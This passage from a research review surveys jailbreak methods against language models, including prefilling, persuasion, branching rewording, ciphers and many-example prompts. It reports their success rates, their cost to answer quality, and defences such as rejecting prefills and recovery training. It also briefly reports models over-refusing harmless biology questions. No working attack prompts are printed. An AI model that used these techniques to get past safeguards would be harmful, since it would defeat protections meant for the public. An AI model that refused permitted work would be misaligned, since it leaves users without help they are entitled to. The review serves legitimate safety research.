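Some of Fable 5's advantage comes from replying less often. It returned text for 56% of the branching and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Empty replies may come from filters outside the model, in which case they are weak evidence about its training. Among attempts that got a reply, the branching method succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Success rates for persuasion still differed, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

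The most surprising result is that persuasion succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. However, Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which could explain some of the increase. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped every family about equally, whereas most of the increase was in persuasion. But the attacker gets only one try at a persuasive prompt and no feedback, so the quality of its writing could matter more there. The size of the change is uncertain without a rerun of Fable 5 using the newer attacker.

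About a fifth of the confirmed harmful replies that Franco sampled from Fable 5.1 under persuasion opened with refusing, defensive or educational language, then supplied the harmful content anyway. A model might decline to help with manipulation, then list the tactics as warning signs. A jailbreak therefore doesn't require an agreeing opening, and persuasion must work partly in a different way from prefilling.

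### How long it takes experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses expert time to measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Success rates for single requests don't show this. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to get answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method.

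The time needed to get past refusals varies widely, even for a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Similar requests took about 30 minutes with one company's latest model and five hours with another's. Davies attributes improvements in robustness mainly to companies' investment in particular defences, including separate filters. In a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness.

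An outsider should expect to need more than these hours. OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and versions of models without some protections. It also switched off some defences so that they could examine others. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

Testers have kept finding jailbreaks in newer models. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided. According to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's documentation, the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours.

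Anthropic had a better result with Fable 5. SC Media reported in June 2026 that a public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, only two that worked on particular simple tasks. But Franco collected 620 harmful replies from the same model. Both findings can be true because getting one harmful reply somewhere among thousands of requests is much easier than finding a method that works on nearly all of them. The bounty also tested the model together with its other safeguards.

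### How the two workarounds compare

The main practical difference is that prefilling requires control over the assistant's turn, while most elaborate prompts need only a text box. Prompts made of many example dialogues are an exception, since their standard form requires an interface that accepts an invented conversation history. They resemble prefilling in that someone other than the model writes the assistant's words, though in earlier turns. Searching for a suffix usually requires access to the model's parameters, but using an existing one does not.

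The FAR.AI study showed that prefills transfer easily among open-weight models. They transfer less reliably to recent commercial models. The same fixed prefill worked on most requests with Gemini 3 Flash Preview but almost none with Claude Haiku 4.5.

General methods carry over between models better than individual prompts, which are often more specific to one model. The role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 worked on 97% with GPT-3.5 and none with Claude. By contrast, about 128 example dialogues were enough to make five models from four developers give harmful answers on a personality test, although its yes-or-no questions were much milder than requests for weapons instructions. Even when the method stays the same, models fail on different subjects. Across Franco's branching and persuasion tests, requests about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus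 4.8 and never on Fable 5.1, while requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1.

A provider can end prefilling on its own service at once by rejecting prefilled replies, as Anthropic has done. It can't block elaborate prompts the same way, because it has to accept text from users. It can train against known prompts and check that they stay blocked. OpenAI tests new models against previously found jailbreaks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fixed set of tests can't show how a model would handle a new prompt, and results for Fable 5.1 suggest that an update can weaken resistance to one family of prompts while improving it elsewhere. Its success rate for child-safety requests under the branching method was about half that of Fable 5.

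None of this helps with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can't patch those copies, so any prefill or prompt that works on them will keep working. Davies reports that closed models took about 15 times as long to break as open-weight ones.

### What ordinary users do

There is much less evidence about ordinary users than about experts. In 2023, people shared role-play prompts on social media and on a website where visitors could vote for them. Wei and colleagues tested four of the most popular prompts. On GPT-4, three worked for at least half of the requests and the fourth worked for none, so votes were only a rough guide to whether a prompt worked.

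People still post supposed jailbreaks soon after a model's release, and these are hard to assess. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, someone claimed to have broken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Davies points out that posts and company reports can seem to conflict because they concern different requests. For example, a model that is easy to provoke into an offensive remark may be very hard to break on biological weapons.

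Some people use elaborate prompts because the model has refused something harmless, and developers have used prefills for the same reason. Safeguards can also affect harmless questions without an outright refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand the conversation to the less capable Opus 4.8. A student whose question triggers this has a reason to reword it or explain what it is for.

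The need for such workarounds may be declining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports fewer excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. But an honest explanation added after a mistaken refusal can look much like a persuasive jailbreak. A model that learned to distrust every stated purpose would resist persuasion better but also refuse more people who state their purpose honestly.

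## Whether the workarounds make the answers worse

A model that has stopped refusing can still give a bad answer. The prompt may be confusing, the prefill may cut off the model's reasoning, or the model may never have been able to answer correctly. Most success rates don't separate good answers from bad ones. This matters for judging risk, because if getting past a refusal also halves a model's accuracy on technical questions, safety tuning still provides some protection.

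### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Some replies contain no refusal but still don't answer the request, such as those that only translated it back into English. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. The average success rate was 68.3% when they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 26.8% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were.

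Human readers also find many empty replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. One set contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of jailbreak prompt, excluding explicit refusals. The annotators considered only 73 of the replies (22%) successful jailbreaks.

Replies like these are also hard to grade automatically. A judge that called every reply in that set a failure would have been right 78% of the time, so high accuracy doesn't show that a judge can recognize successes. The widely used JailbreakBench judge agreed with the annotators on 85.5% of the replies, but they agreed with it on only 64.7% of the replies it called successful. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the annotators 95.2% of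 the time and wrongly passed 3.9% of the failures.

Even perfect agreement with annotators wouldn't show that the answers were correct. A convincing set of instructions can contain one wrong step that ruins the result, and noticing it takes expertise that few annotators have. Testing the instructions would be dangerous and often illegal.

### The StrongREJECT warning

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, warned early on that published success rates exaggerated what jailbreaks achieve. They tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for jailbreaking GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The paper that reported this rate showed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues read GPT-4's full replies, they found them mostly vague or incoherent, with nothing anyone could act on.

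Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 harmful requests and a scoring method. The researchers chose requests that leading models refused and whose answers someone with internet access could write within an hour, so that graders could check them. A language model then reads each reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

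$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is specificity and $c$ is convincingness. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness has $s=0.5$ and $c=1$, so it scores 0.75. A reply with the lowest rating on both scores zero, the same as a refusal.

To test StrongREJECT, the researchers paid people to rate 1,361 replies. On a scale of 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT's average error was 0.01. The researchers also ranked jailbreaks by how well they worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The phrase-matching ranking correlated negatively with the human one (–0.39), so it tended to favor jailbreaks that people found less effective. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

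The researchers then scored 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests. Most were much weaker than their reputations, and only six averaged more than 0.3 on GPT-4o. The best methods used a second language model to reword the request or argue for it. The models were still far from safe, because someone who tried all 37 jailbreaks and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged 0.95.

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. They tested jailbreak prompts on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety tuning. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any change in the quality of its answers had to come from the prompt. They also wrapped 171 harmless multiple-choice questions in the same prompts and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that got the fewest refusals from ordinary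 models tended to damage the answers most.

That correlation may be partly an artefact, because the researchers counted refusals by matching phrases. A prompt that makes a model produce gibberish would score as both very good at avoiding refusals and very damaging. But the damage was the more important finding, and it doesn't depend on how the researchers counted refusals.

StrongREJECT has a limit of its own. It rewards a convincing answer, and a confident fabrication can be convincing.

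### Marking answers against a key

To measure whether jailbreaks make answers less correct, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. They needed questions with known answers and a measure of how well the model would do if it had never learned to refuse, and harmful questions rarely provide either. Without that measure, a wrong answer could mean either that the jailbreak had done damage or that the model was already bad at the subject.

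They created the refusals in three ways:

- A system message told the model not to answer questions on the subject, and the jailbreaks could not change that message. Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of maths questions.
- Fine-tuning on examples of refusals made the same model refuse 95.5% of them.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the safety tuning it already had. They rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers and the logic, and the model refused 92.8% of them.

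An odd subject might make a problem harder even without a jailbreak. To control for this, the researchers also rewrote each problem given to Claude to be about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems Claude solved in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

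Here $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before the researchers trained it to refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Suppose that under some jailbreak it answers 400 problems out of 1,000 and gets 188 of them right. Its accuracy on the answered problems is 47%, and the tax is

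$$\frac{93.9 - 47}{93.9} \approx 0.50$$

or about 50%. The 600 refusals lower the success rate but have no effect on the tax.

Separating the two measures shows what went wrong, but a jailbreak's usefulness depends on both. If one method gets a model to answer 20% of problems with no tax, and another gets the same model to answer 99% with a tax of 91%, the first yields a correct answer on about 19% of tries and the second on about 8%. When a method rarely works, the tax will also look smaller than it is if the model answers mainly the easier questions.

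Multiple-choice questions complicate the measure further, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. The biology questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2%, so even if its score dropped to the level of guessing, the tax would be only 68%. If its score fell to 52.1%, the tax would be 34%, but the model would have lost half of its advantage over guessing.

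### Losses of up to 91%

PAIR, one of the methods that use a second model to reword the request, caused the largest loss of accuracy. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by up to 91%, which would leave the model correct on fewer than one in ten of the problems it answered. A prompt filled with example dialogues caused little loss of accuracy in either maths or biology.

Nikolić and colleagues checked that the artificial refusals hadn't caused the losses. When they added an instruction to the system message cancelling the earlier instruction to refuse, the model answered as accurately as before. Fine-tuning the model to answer again also preserved most of its accuracy. The models were evidently still able to answer correctly, and the losses came from particular ways of getting past the refusal.

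A jailbreak's success rate gave no clear indication of how much it worsened the answers. On school maths, an optimised suffix and a branching version of the rewording method got answers about equally often but differed greatly in how much they worsened them. On biology, the prompts with many examples got answers to fewer than 20% of questions, yet those answers were about as good as usual.

When the researchers repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the jailbreak tax remained similarly high for most of the attacks. These models normally scored 82.1% and 95.1% on school maths. On biology questions, the jailbreaks that most often got past the larger model's refusals also tended to reduce its accuracy the most.

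The jailbreaks did not consistently reduce accuracy more on harder problems. On the most difficult level of a set of competition problems, where Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 44.5%, PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy, while translation and the branching method each removed more than 40%. But PAIR and the branching method, which both reword the request, removed an even larger share on school maths.

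Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell less, by up to 26%, when the two rewording methods got it to answer over 99% of the problems about harmful subjects. This isn't directly comparable with the Llama results, since the questions and the way of producing refusals were both different. But it shows that workarounds can reduce accuracy when the refusals come from a commercial model's own safety tuning.

Wrong answers can look competent. In one of the rewritten problems, the model had to work out how much more one smuggler would earn than another after 20 shipments. With 100 example dialogues in its prompt, it gave a detailed explanation but split the shipments wrongly between two rates of pay, and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge that didn't work out the answer itself might well have rated the reply as specific and convincing.

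### Newer models lose much less

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much jailbreaks worsen the answers of more capable models. They put harmless science questions into 28 jailbreak prompts and gave the prompts to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They tested Opus 4.6 both normally and at its maximum thinking setting.

The researchers used questions from five multiple-choice tests as a stand-in for dangerous biology. For each combination of prompt, test and model, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting detailed reasoning or a self-critique, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. They calculated the loss in the same way as the jailbreak tax, except that they counted unanswered questions as wrong.

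On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The table shows percent accuracy without a jailbreak and averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
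| Practical virology (VCT) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 87.3 |

Most of the remaining loss on Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning test, where the model lost 24.5% of its accuracy. The average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. The cloning test seems to have only 33 questions, since all its baseline scores are multiples of one thirty-third, and 97.0% would then mean 32 correct answers. With so few questions, a few more mistakes in the baseline run would have made the loss look noticeably smaller.

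That test also shows why the accuracy that remains after a jailbreak matters more for judging risk than the fraction lost. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 fell from 75.8% to 62.7%, a relative loss of 17%. With maximum thinking, it lost a larger fraction, 24.5%, but its jailbroken score was higher, at 73.2%. On all five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

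Much of the improvement comes from models getting better at reading the ciphers used in most of the prompts. In replies to the graduate-level questions, successful decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. On prompts without ciphers, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% for more capable models.

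### Reasoning, length and longer tasks

The loss also depended on the type of task. To estimate how much each test relies on reasoning, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' scores with and without reasoning first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on biosecurity knowledge and 25 points on the graduate-level questions. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the biosecurity test and 21.8% on the graduate-level questions.

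Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models generally lost more accuracy on the tests that needed more reasoning. Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question. Five tests are too few to establish the connection firmly, especially as they also differ in subject and length. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost only 5.5% on the graduate-level questions, slightly less than on virology, even though reasoning had helped much less on virology.

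This is consistent with the finding that the tax was no higher on harder maths. School and competition maths both require reasoning through several steps, so they differ in difficulty but not in whether they test recall or reasoning.

Answers tended to get worse as prompts added more tokens to a question. The rank correlation between added length and this decline was 0.69, and it held separately for prompts with and without ciphers. After accounting for length, the researchers found no clear effect from how unusual the added text was.

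Losses were much larger in a preliminary test of longer tasks. An AI agent had to complete open-ended biology assignments by searching, delegating parts of the work to other agents and combining the results. The researchers used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals and tried nine of the jailbreaks on 30 tasks each. The agent's average score fell by 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The same model's losses on the question-and-answer tests were 8–15%.

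One possible explanation is that small errors accumulate over many steps. Another is that the researchers had not adapted the jailbreaks well to agents. With the encoded prompts, for example, they wanted the agent to keep using the encoding throughout, but it did so only part of the time. Zhu and colleagues suspect that one of the other prompts did badly because it interfered with the task's instructions, and they expect someone targeting agents to design it differently. The 40% figure is therefore a weak guide to how much performance a determined attacker would lose.

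### Why the two studies disagree

The natural reading is that the workarounds stop making answers worse as models improve. The Llama results seem to count against this, since a 50-fold increase in model size did not reduce the loss in quality, but the two studies tested very different things.

The two studies tested models from different generations, with none in common. Zhu and colleagues compared successive Claude models, which differ in training as well as size, and allowed the strongest one to reason at much greater length. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of one Llama generation.

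The choice of attacks may matter even more. Rewording by a second model caused the largest losses in the earlier study, but the later study didn't test it. Its 28 prompts are fixed templates, most of them with a cipher, so their average loss would probably be lower even on the same model.

This difference could also explain why capability helped in one study but not in the other. A cipher leaves the question intact for any model that can decode it, so a more capable model recovers more of the original question. Rewording can change the question, and if the second model has dropped a number or altered a condition, a more capable target will only solve the wrong problem more reliably. Neither study tested this explanation.

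The later study also tried harder to get good answers, by asking in several ways. No single way was best for more than about a fifth of the combinations, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that using only one would have understated the retained accuracy by several points on most of the jailbreaks. Someone with a real purpose would presumably also try more than one.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues scored every jailbreak, whether or not it could beat a model's safeguards. Their questions were harmless, so the jailbreaks usually had no refusal to overcome. Most of the prompts no longer get past Anthropic's current filters, and we can learn little about actual risk from the quality of answers under a prompt that fails in practice. The earlier study counted only answers from models that had a reason to refuse, so only that study would detect a loss of accuracy caused by answering against a learned refusal.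 Its control suggests that any such loss is small, however, since cancelling the instruction to refuse did not reduce the model's accuracy.

Both studies assume that harmless questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones. They probably are for many purposes, because a model draws on the same knowledge and reasoning in each case. But a developer might train a model to give deliberately vague answers on a dangerous subject, or leave the subject out of its training data, and a test with harmless questions would not detect either.

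### What prefilling costs

A prefill leaves the request unchanged, but the FAR.AI study found that it can make the answer worse, depending on whether the model can still reason. Struppek and colleagues prefilled replies to competition maths problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), using the same 23 types of prefill as in their main study. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and both versions of Qwen3-Next, Thinking and Instruct.

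Prefilling the reasoning stage had mostly failed on GPT-OSS, so the researchers left that stage empty and prefilled the answer. They also wrote a prefill that kept the reasoning stage and was tailored to how GPT-OSS reasons. Without a prefill, the model scored 96.2% on the maths problems and 70.3% on the science questions. The table shows how many percentage points it lost with prefilling.

| Prefill on GPT-OSS-120B | Maths | Science |
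|---|---|---|
| General types, reasoning skipped | 10–54 for almost all types | 14.8 on average |
| Tailored prefill, reasoning kept | 4.8 | 4.1 |

A loss of 54 points on the maths problems is a tax of about 56%. With the three types that worked best across the large models in the main study, GPT-OSS lost 17.4, 33.9 and 37.7 points, or taxes of roughly 18%, 35% and 39%.

Skipping the reasoning stage probably caused much of the loss, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much, because the baseline included reasoning and the researchers report no run that skipped it without adding a prefill. The wording of the prefill must also matter, since losses varied by more than 40 points among prefill types that all skipped reasoning. Some openings may lead the model to work through the problem in its answer, while others push it straight to a conclusion.

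Results from the two Qwen3-Next models support the view that a prefill's effect on accuracy depends mainly on whether the model can still reason. Most prefills lowered their scores on the maths problems slightly or not at all, and a few raised them slightly. The Thinking model kept its reasoning stage, which mostly continued even when the researchers inserted the marker that should have ended it. The Instruct model has no separate reasoning stage and does its working in the answer, after the prefill. Both models lost accuracy mainly with scrambled prefills, which an attacker would have little reason to use because they are also poor at getting past refusals.

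Prefilling can get past refusals without making the answers much worse. The tailored prefill for GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests, as many as the best general type, while preserving most of the model's accuracy on harmless questions. The harmful replies it produced were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general types.

Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss of reasoning often makes no difference, because many harmful requests only need facts. That seems right for the general requests in their study. It would be less true for requests for help adapting a procedure or finding out why it had failed.

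### Prefilled answers against abliterated ones

The FAR.AI researchers also compared prefilled models with abliterated ones. For each harmful request, they selected the most helpful reply from each model, favouring longer ones, and asked GPT-5.2 which was clearer, more complete and deeper. They repeated each comparison with the replies in reverse order.

For GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled reply to the abliterated model's reply in 86.9% of cases. But for Qwen3-Next, it preferred the abliterated model's reply in 85.8% of cases with the Instruct version and 92.2% with the Thinking version. When the prefill was tailored to the Thinking version, GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled reply in 28.5% of cases, up from 7.8%.

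This is surprising because prefilling had worsened GPT-OSS's maths results but not Qwen3-Next's. One explanation is that the harmful requests needed little reasoning, so GPT-OSS could skip it and still write long, detailed replies. But the comparison should favour prefilling, because the researchers could choose from up to 115 prefilled replies to each request and only five from the abliterated model. It also didn't measure whether the replies were correct, since GPT-5.2 judged only how thorough they were.

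The abliterated models may also differ in quality. The abliterated GPT-OSS came from a different maker than the two abliterated Qwen models. If the GPT-OSS edit did more damage, prefilling would look better by comparison on that model.

Evidence on whether abliteration makes a model's answers worse is mixed. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested abliterated versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five standard tests of knowledge and common sense. No score fell by more than 1.2 points, and all five of Llama's rose slightly. Fine-tuning on harmful examples did far more damage, reducing Llama's score on one set of easy science questions from 73.9% to 42.4%.

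*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) also found little change after removing the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The largest drop on a test of general knowledge was from 74.7% to 72.6%. But the models had to answer within four tokens, so the test couldn't reveal any damage to their reasoning.

Removing a model's refusal direction, known as abliteration, may weaken its reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), it generally lowered the scores of four reasoning models on competition maths, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. An abliterated model is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model could do if it had never learned to refuse. A prefilled model that performs as well as an abliterated one may still fall short of its full ability.

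### Which features cost quality

Rewriting the question causes the largest measured drop in answer quality, though the effect depends on the request. Souly and colleagues described PAIR as effective, while Nikolić and colleagues found it the most damaging method they tested. These findings are compatible because a request for general advice can be reworded somewhat and still get a useful answer, whereas changing a single number can make a maths problem unsolvable. Telling the second model to leave the question unchanged didn't fully prevent the damage. The branching method included that instruction and still reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest maths problems. Either the second model sometimes failed to follow the instruction, or the story it built around the question was distracting enough to cause mistakes.

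Encoding a request makes the answer much worse when the model struggles to read the code, but much less so when it reads the code easily. Having to work in the code makes the answer worse still. Guo and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. This may be one reason some encoded prompts reduced performance so much more in the agent test than on single questions.

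Length itself probably matters less than these burdens, which long prompts often carry. Prompts with up to 200 example dialogues reduce Llama's accuracy only slightly, because the real question still appears in plain words at the end. A long prompt is likely to do more harm if the extra text contains rules to follow or material to decode. Optimised suffixes, which add no task for the model, barely reduce accuracy on any of the Claude models.

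Skipping the reasoning stage makes a model much worse at problems that need several steps, but the model keeps most of its ability if the prefill lets it reason or the prompt leaves the question readable. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on poor answers as a safeguard unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. The evidence supports that advice for factual questions put to a strong recent model. The loss could still be substantial on long, multi-step projects, but the only direct measurement here is the agent test, which used 30 tasks and imperfectly adapted prompts.

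## What developers do against prefills and elaborate prompts

To counter both workarounds, developers can limit what customers write into the conversation, train the model to return to refusing, check the reply while the model is producing it, or run separate classifiers on the request and the answer. Only training changes the model's parameters, so it is the only one of these protections that comes with a downloaded model.

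A defence also has to work against attackers who know about it and adapt. Most published tests use standard attacks that predate the defence, so their results are probably close to a best case.

### Refusing to accept a prefill

The simplest measure is to reject any request that ends with the start of a reply. Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform* release notes on 5 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not support prefilling, but gave no reason. According to its *Migration guide*, Sonnet 4.6 and later models don't support it either and return an error. Anthropic explains the change in its prompting guide by saying that models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, to make prefilling unnecessary for most of its uses. The guide does not present the change as a safety measure.

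Developers already could not combine prefilling with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* explained in 2025. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that thinking is always on in that model, so the old rule would have prevented prefilling there anyway.

Prefill attacks no longer work on these models through Anthropic's own service. Developers who used prefills to set the output format can instead use a feature that constrains replies to a given structure. To resume an interrupted reply, developers now quote its last words in the user's message and ask the model to continue. Because the quoted words are in the user's message, they no longer appear to be the start of the model's own answer.

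The ban covers only the last assistant turn. Anthropic still accepts assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, so developers can invent earlier replies. Older models still accept prefills.

Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also rejected any change to temperature and the related sampling settings on its Opus models. Its documentation does not describe this restriction as a defence, but Qi and colleagues found that varying such settings can be an effective attack. A customer can still repeat a request at the default settings.

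On Opus 5.5, Anthropic's interface also checks whether the conversation before a piece of reasoning has changed since the model wrote it. On accounts created since 31 August 2026, a developer who edits the earlier conversation and then resubmits the reasoning gets an error by default.

Some other companies still allow prefilling. DeepSeek and Mistral both document it as a feature, and Brůna and colleagues prefilled Gemini 3 Flash Preview through Google's interface for their September 2026 study.

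Unlike most defences, rejecting prefills can't be defeated by better wording. An attacker has to switch to another method, but other methods still sometimes work. All three Anthropic models in Franco's study were released after Anthropic withdrew prefilling, and rewording by a second model still succeeded on 5% to 9% of attempts. The restriction exists only on the provider's servers, so it doesn't protect open-weight models.

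### Training the model to recover

Ordinary safety tuning mostly makes compliant openings rare. To change what happens after one, Qi and colleagues train the model on what they call safety recovery examples, in which a response starts to answer a harmful request and then abruptly refuses. Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to produce the refusal from there. A second set of examples pairs harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own original replies $y'$, so that it doesn't forget how to help. Training minimises

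$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

where $\alpha = 0.2$ sets the weight on safety. Half of the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

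| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

General helpfulness barely changed. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. The training also helped against attacks that involve no prefill, which supports the idea that they exploit the same weakness as prefills. But the optimised suffix still worked about half as often as before, so stopping it must take more than teaching the model to recover from a bad opening.

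The longest prefill in that test was well within the range the model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues tried much longer ones on a Gemma-2-9B model with the same kind of training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. That is far better than the original model, which almost never refused, but the protection weakens as the prefill gets longer. Training on longer openings would presumably help, though an attacker could also use a longer prefill.

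### Training against the worst insertion

A reply can also begin as a refusal and turn harmful later, and recovery training transfers only partly to this case. Lyu and colleagues therefore train against harmful text at any position in the reply, choosing the position where the current model is most likely to go wrong.

For each harmful request, they take a normal refusal, cut it off at 32 random positions and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. They then score the 32 partial replies $\tau$ by

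$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

$H$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. A high score means that the model is much more likely to continue the harmful answer than to go back to refusing. The researchers pick the partial reply with the highest score and train the model to refuse from that point.

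This resembles adversarial training in image recognition, where developers search for the distortion that most increases a classifier's error and then train on it. They repeat the search as the model changes, so the training keeps targeting the remaining weaknesses.

The table compares the result with that of recovery training, which Lyu and colleagues repeated on the same models. It shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with 100 tokens of harmful text.

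| Model and training | Prefill | Insertion in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, recovery from prefills | 20.9 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, worst insertion | 21.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recovery from prefills | 29.0 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worst insertion | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recovery from prefills | 22.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, worst insertion | 29.2 | 6.6 |

Training against insertions worked very well on insertions, but it was no better overall against prefills, and on Gemma it was worse at every length tested. Since prefilling is the easier attack and needs the same access, the practical gain is modest. The training probably helps less against prefills because a random position in a refusal almost always follows some refusal text, so the model is rarely trained to recover from a reply that was harmful from the first word. An obvious next step would be to mix insertion and prefill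 examples.

The attack success rates against recovery training are also much higher here than in the original study, partly because the prefills are longer. Lyu and colleagues also trained with harmful openings of a fixed 50 tokens instead of varying their length, and their scoring by refusal phrases probably exaggerates the rates.

Training against insertions made elaborate prompts less effective. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, and that of the rewording method PAIR from 7.5% to 1.0%. These results compare the retrained model only with the original, so they don't show whether simpler recovery training would have done as well. They also don't measure how often the retrained model refuses harmless requests.

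### Other training methods

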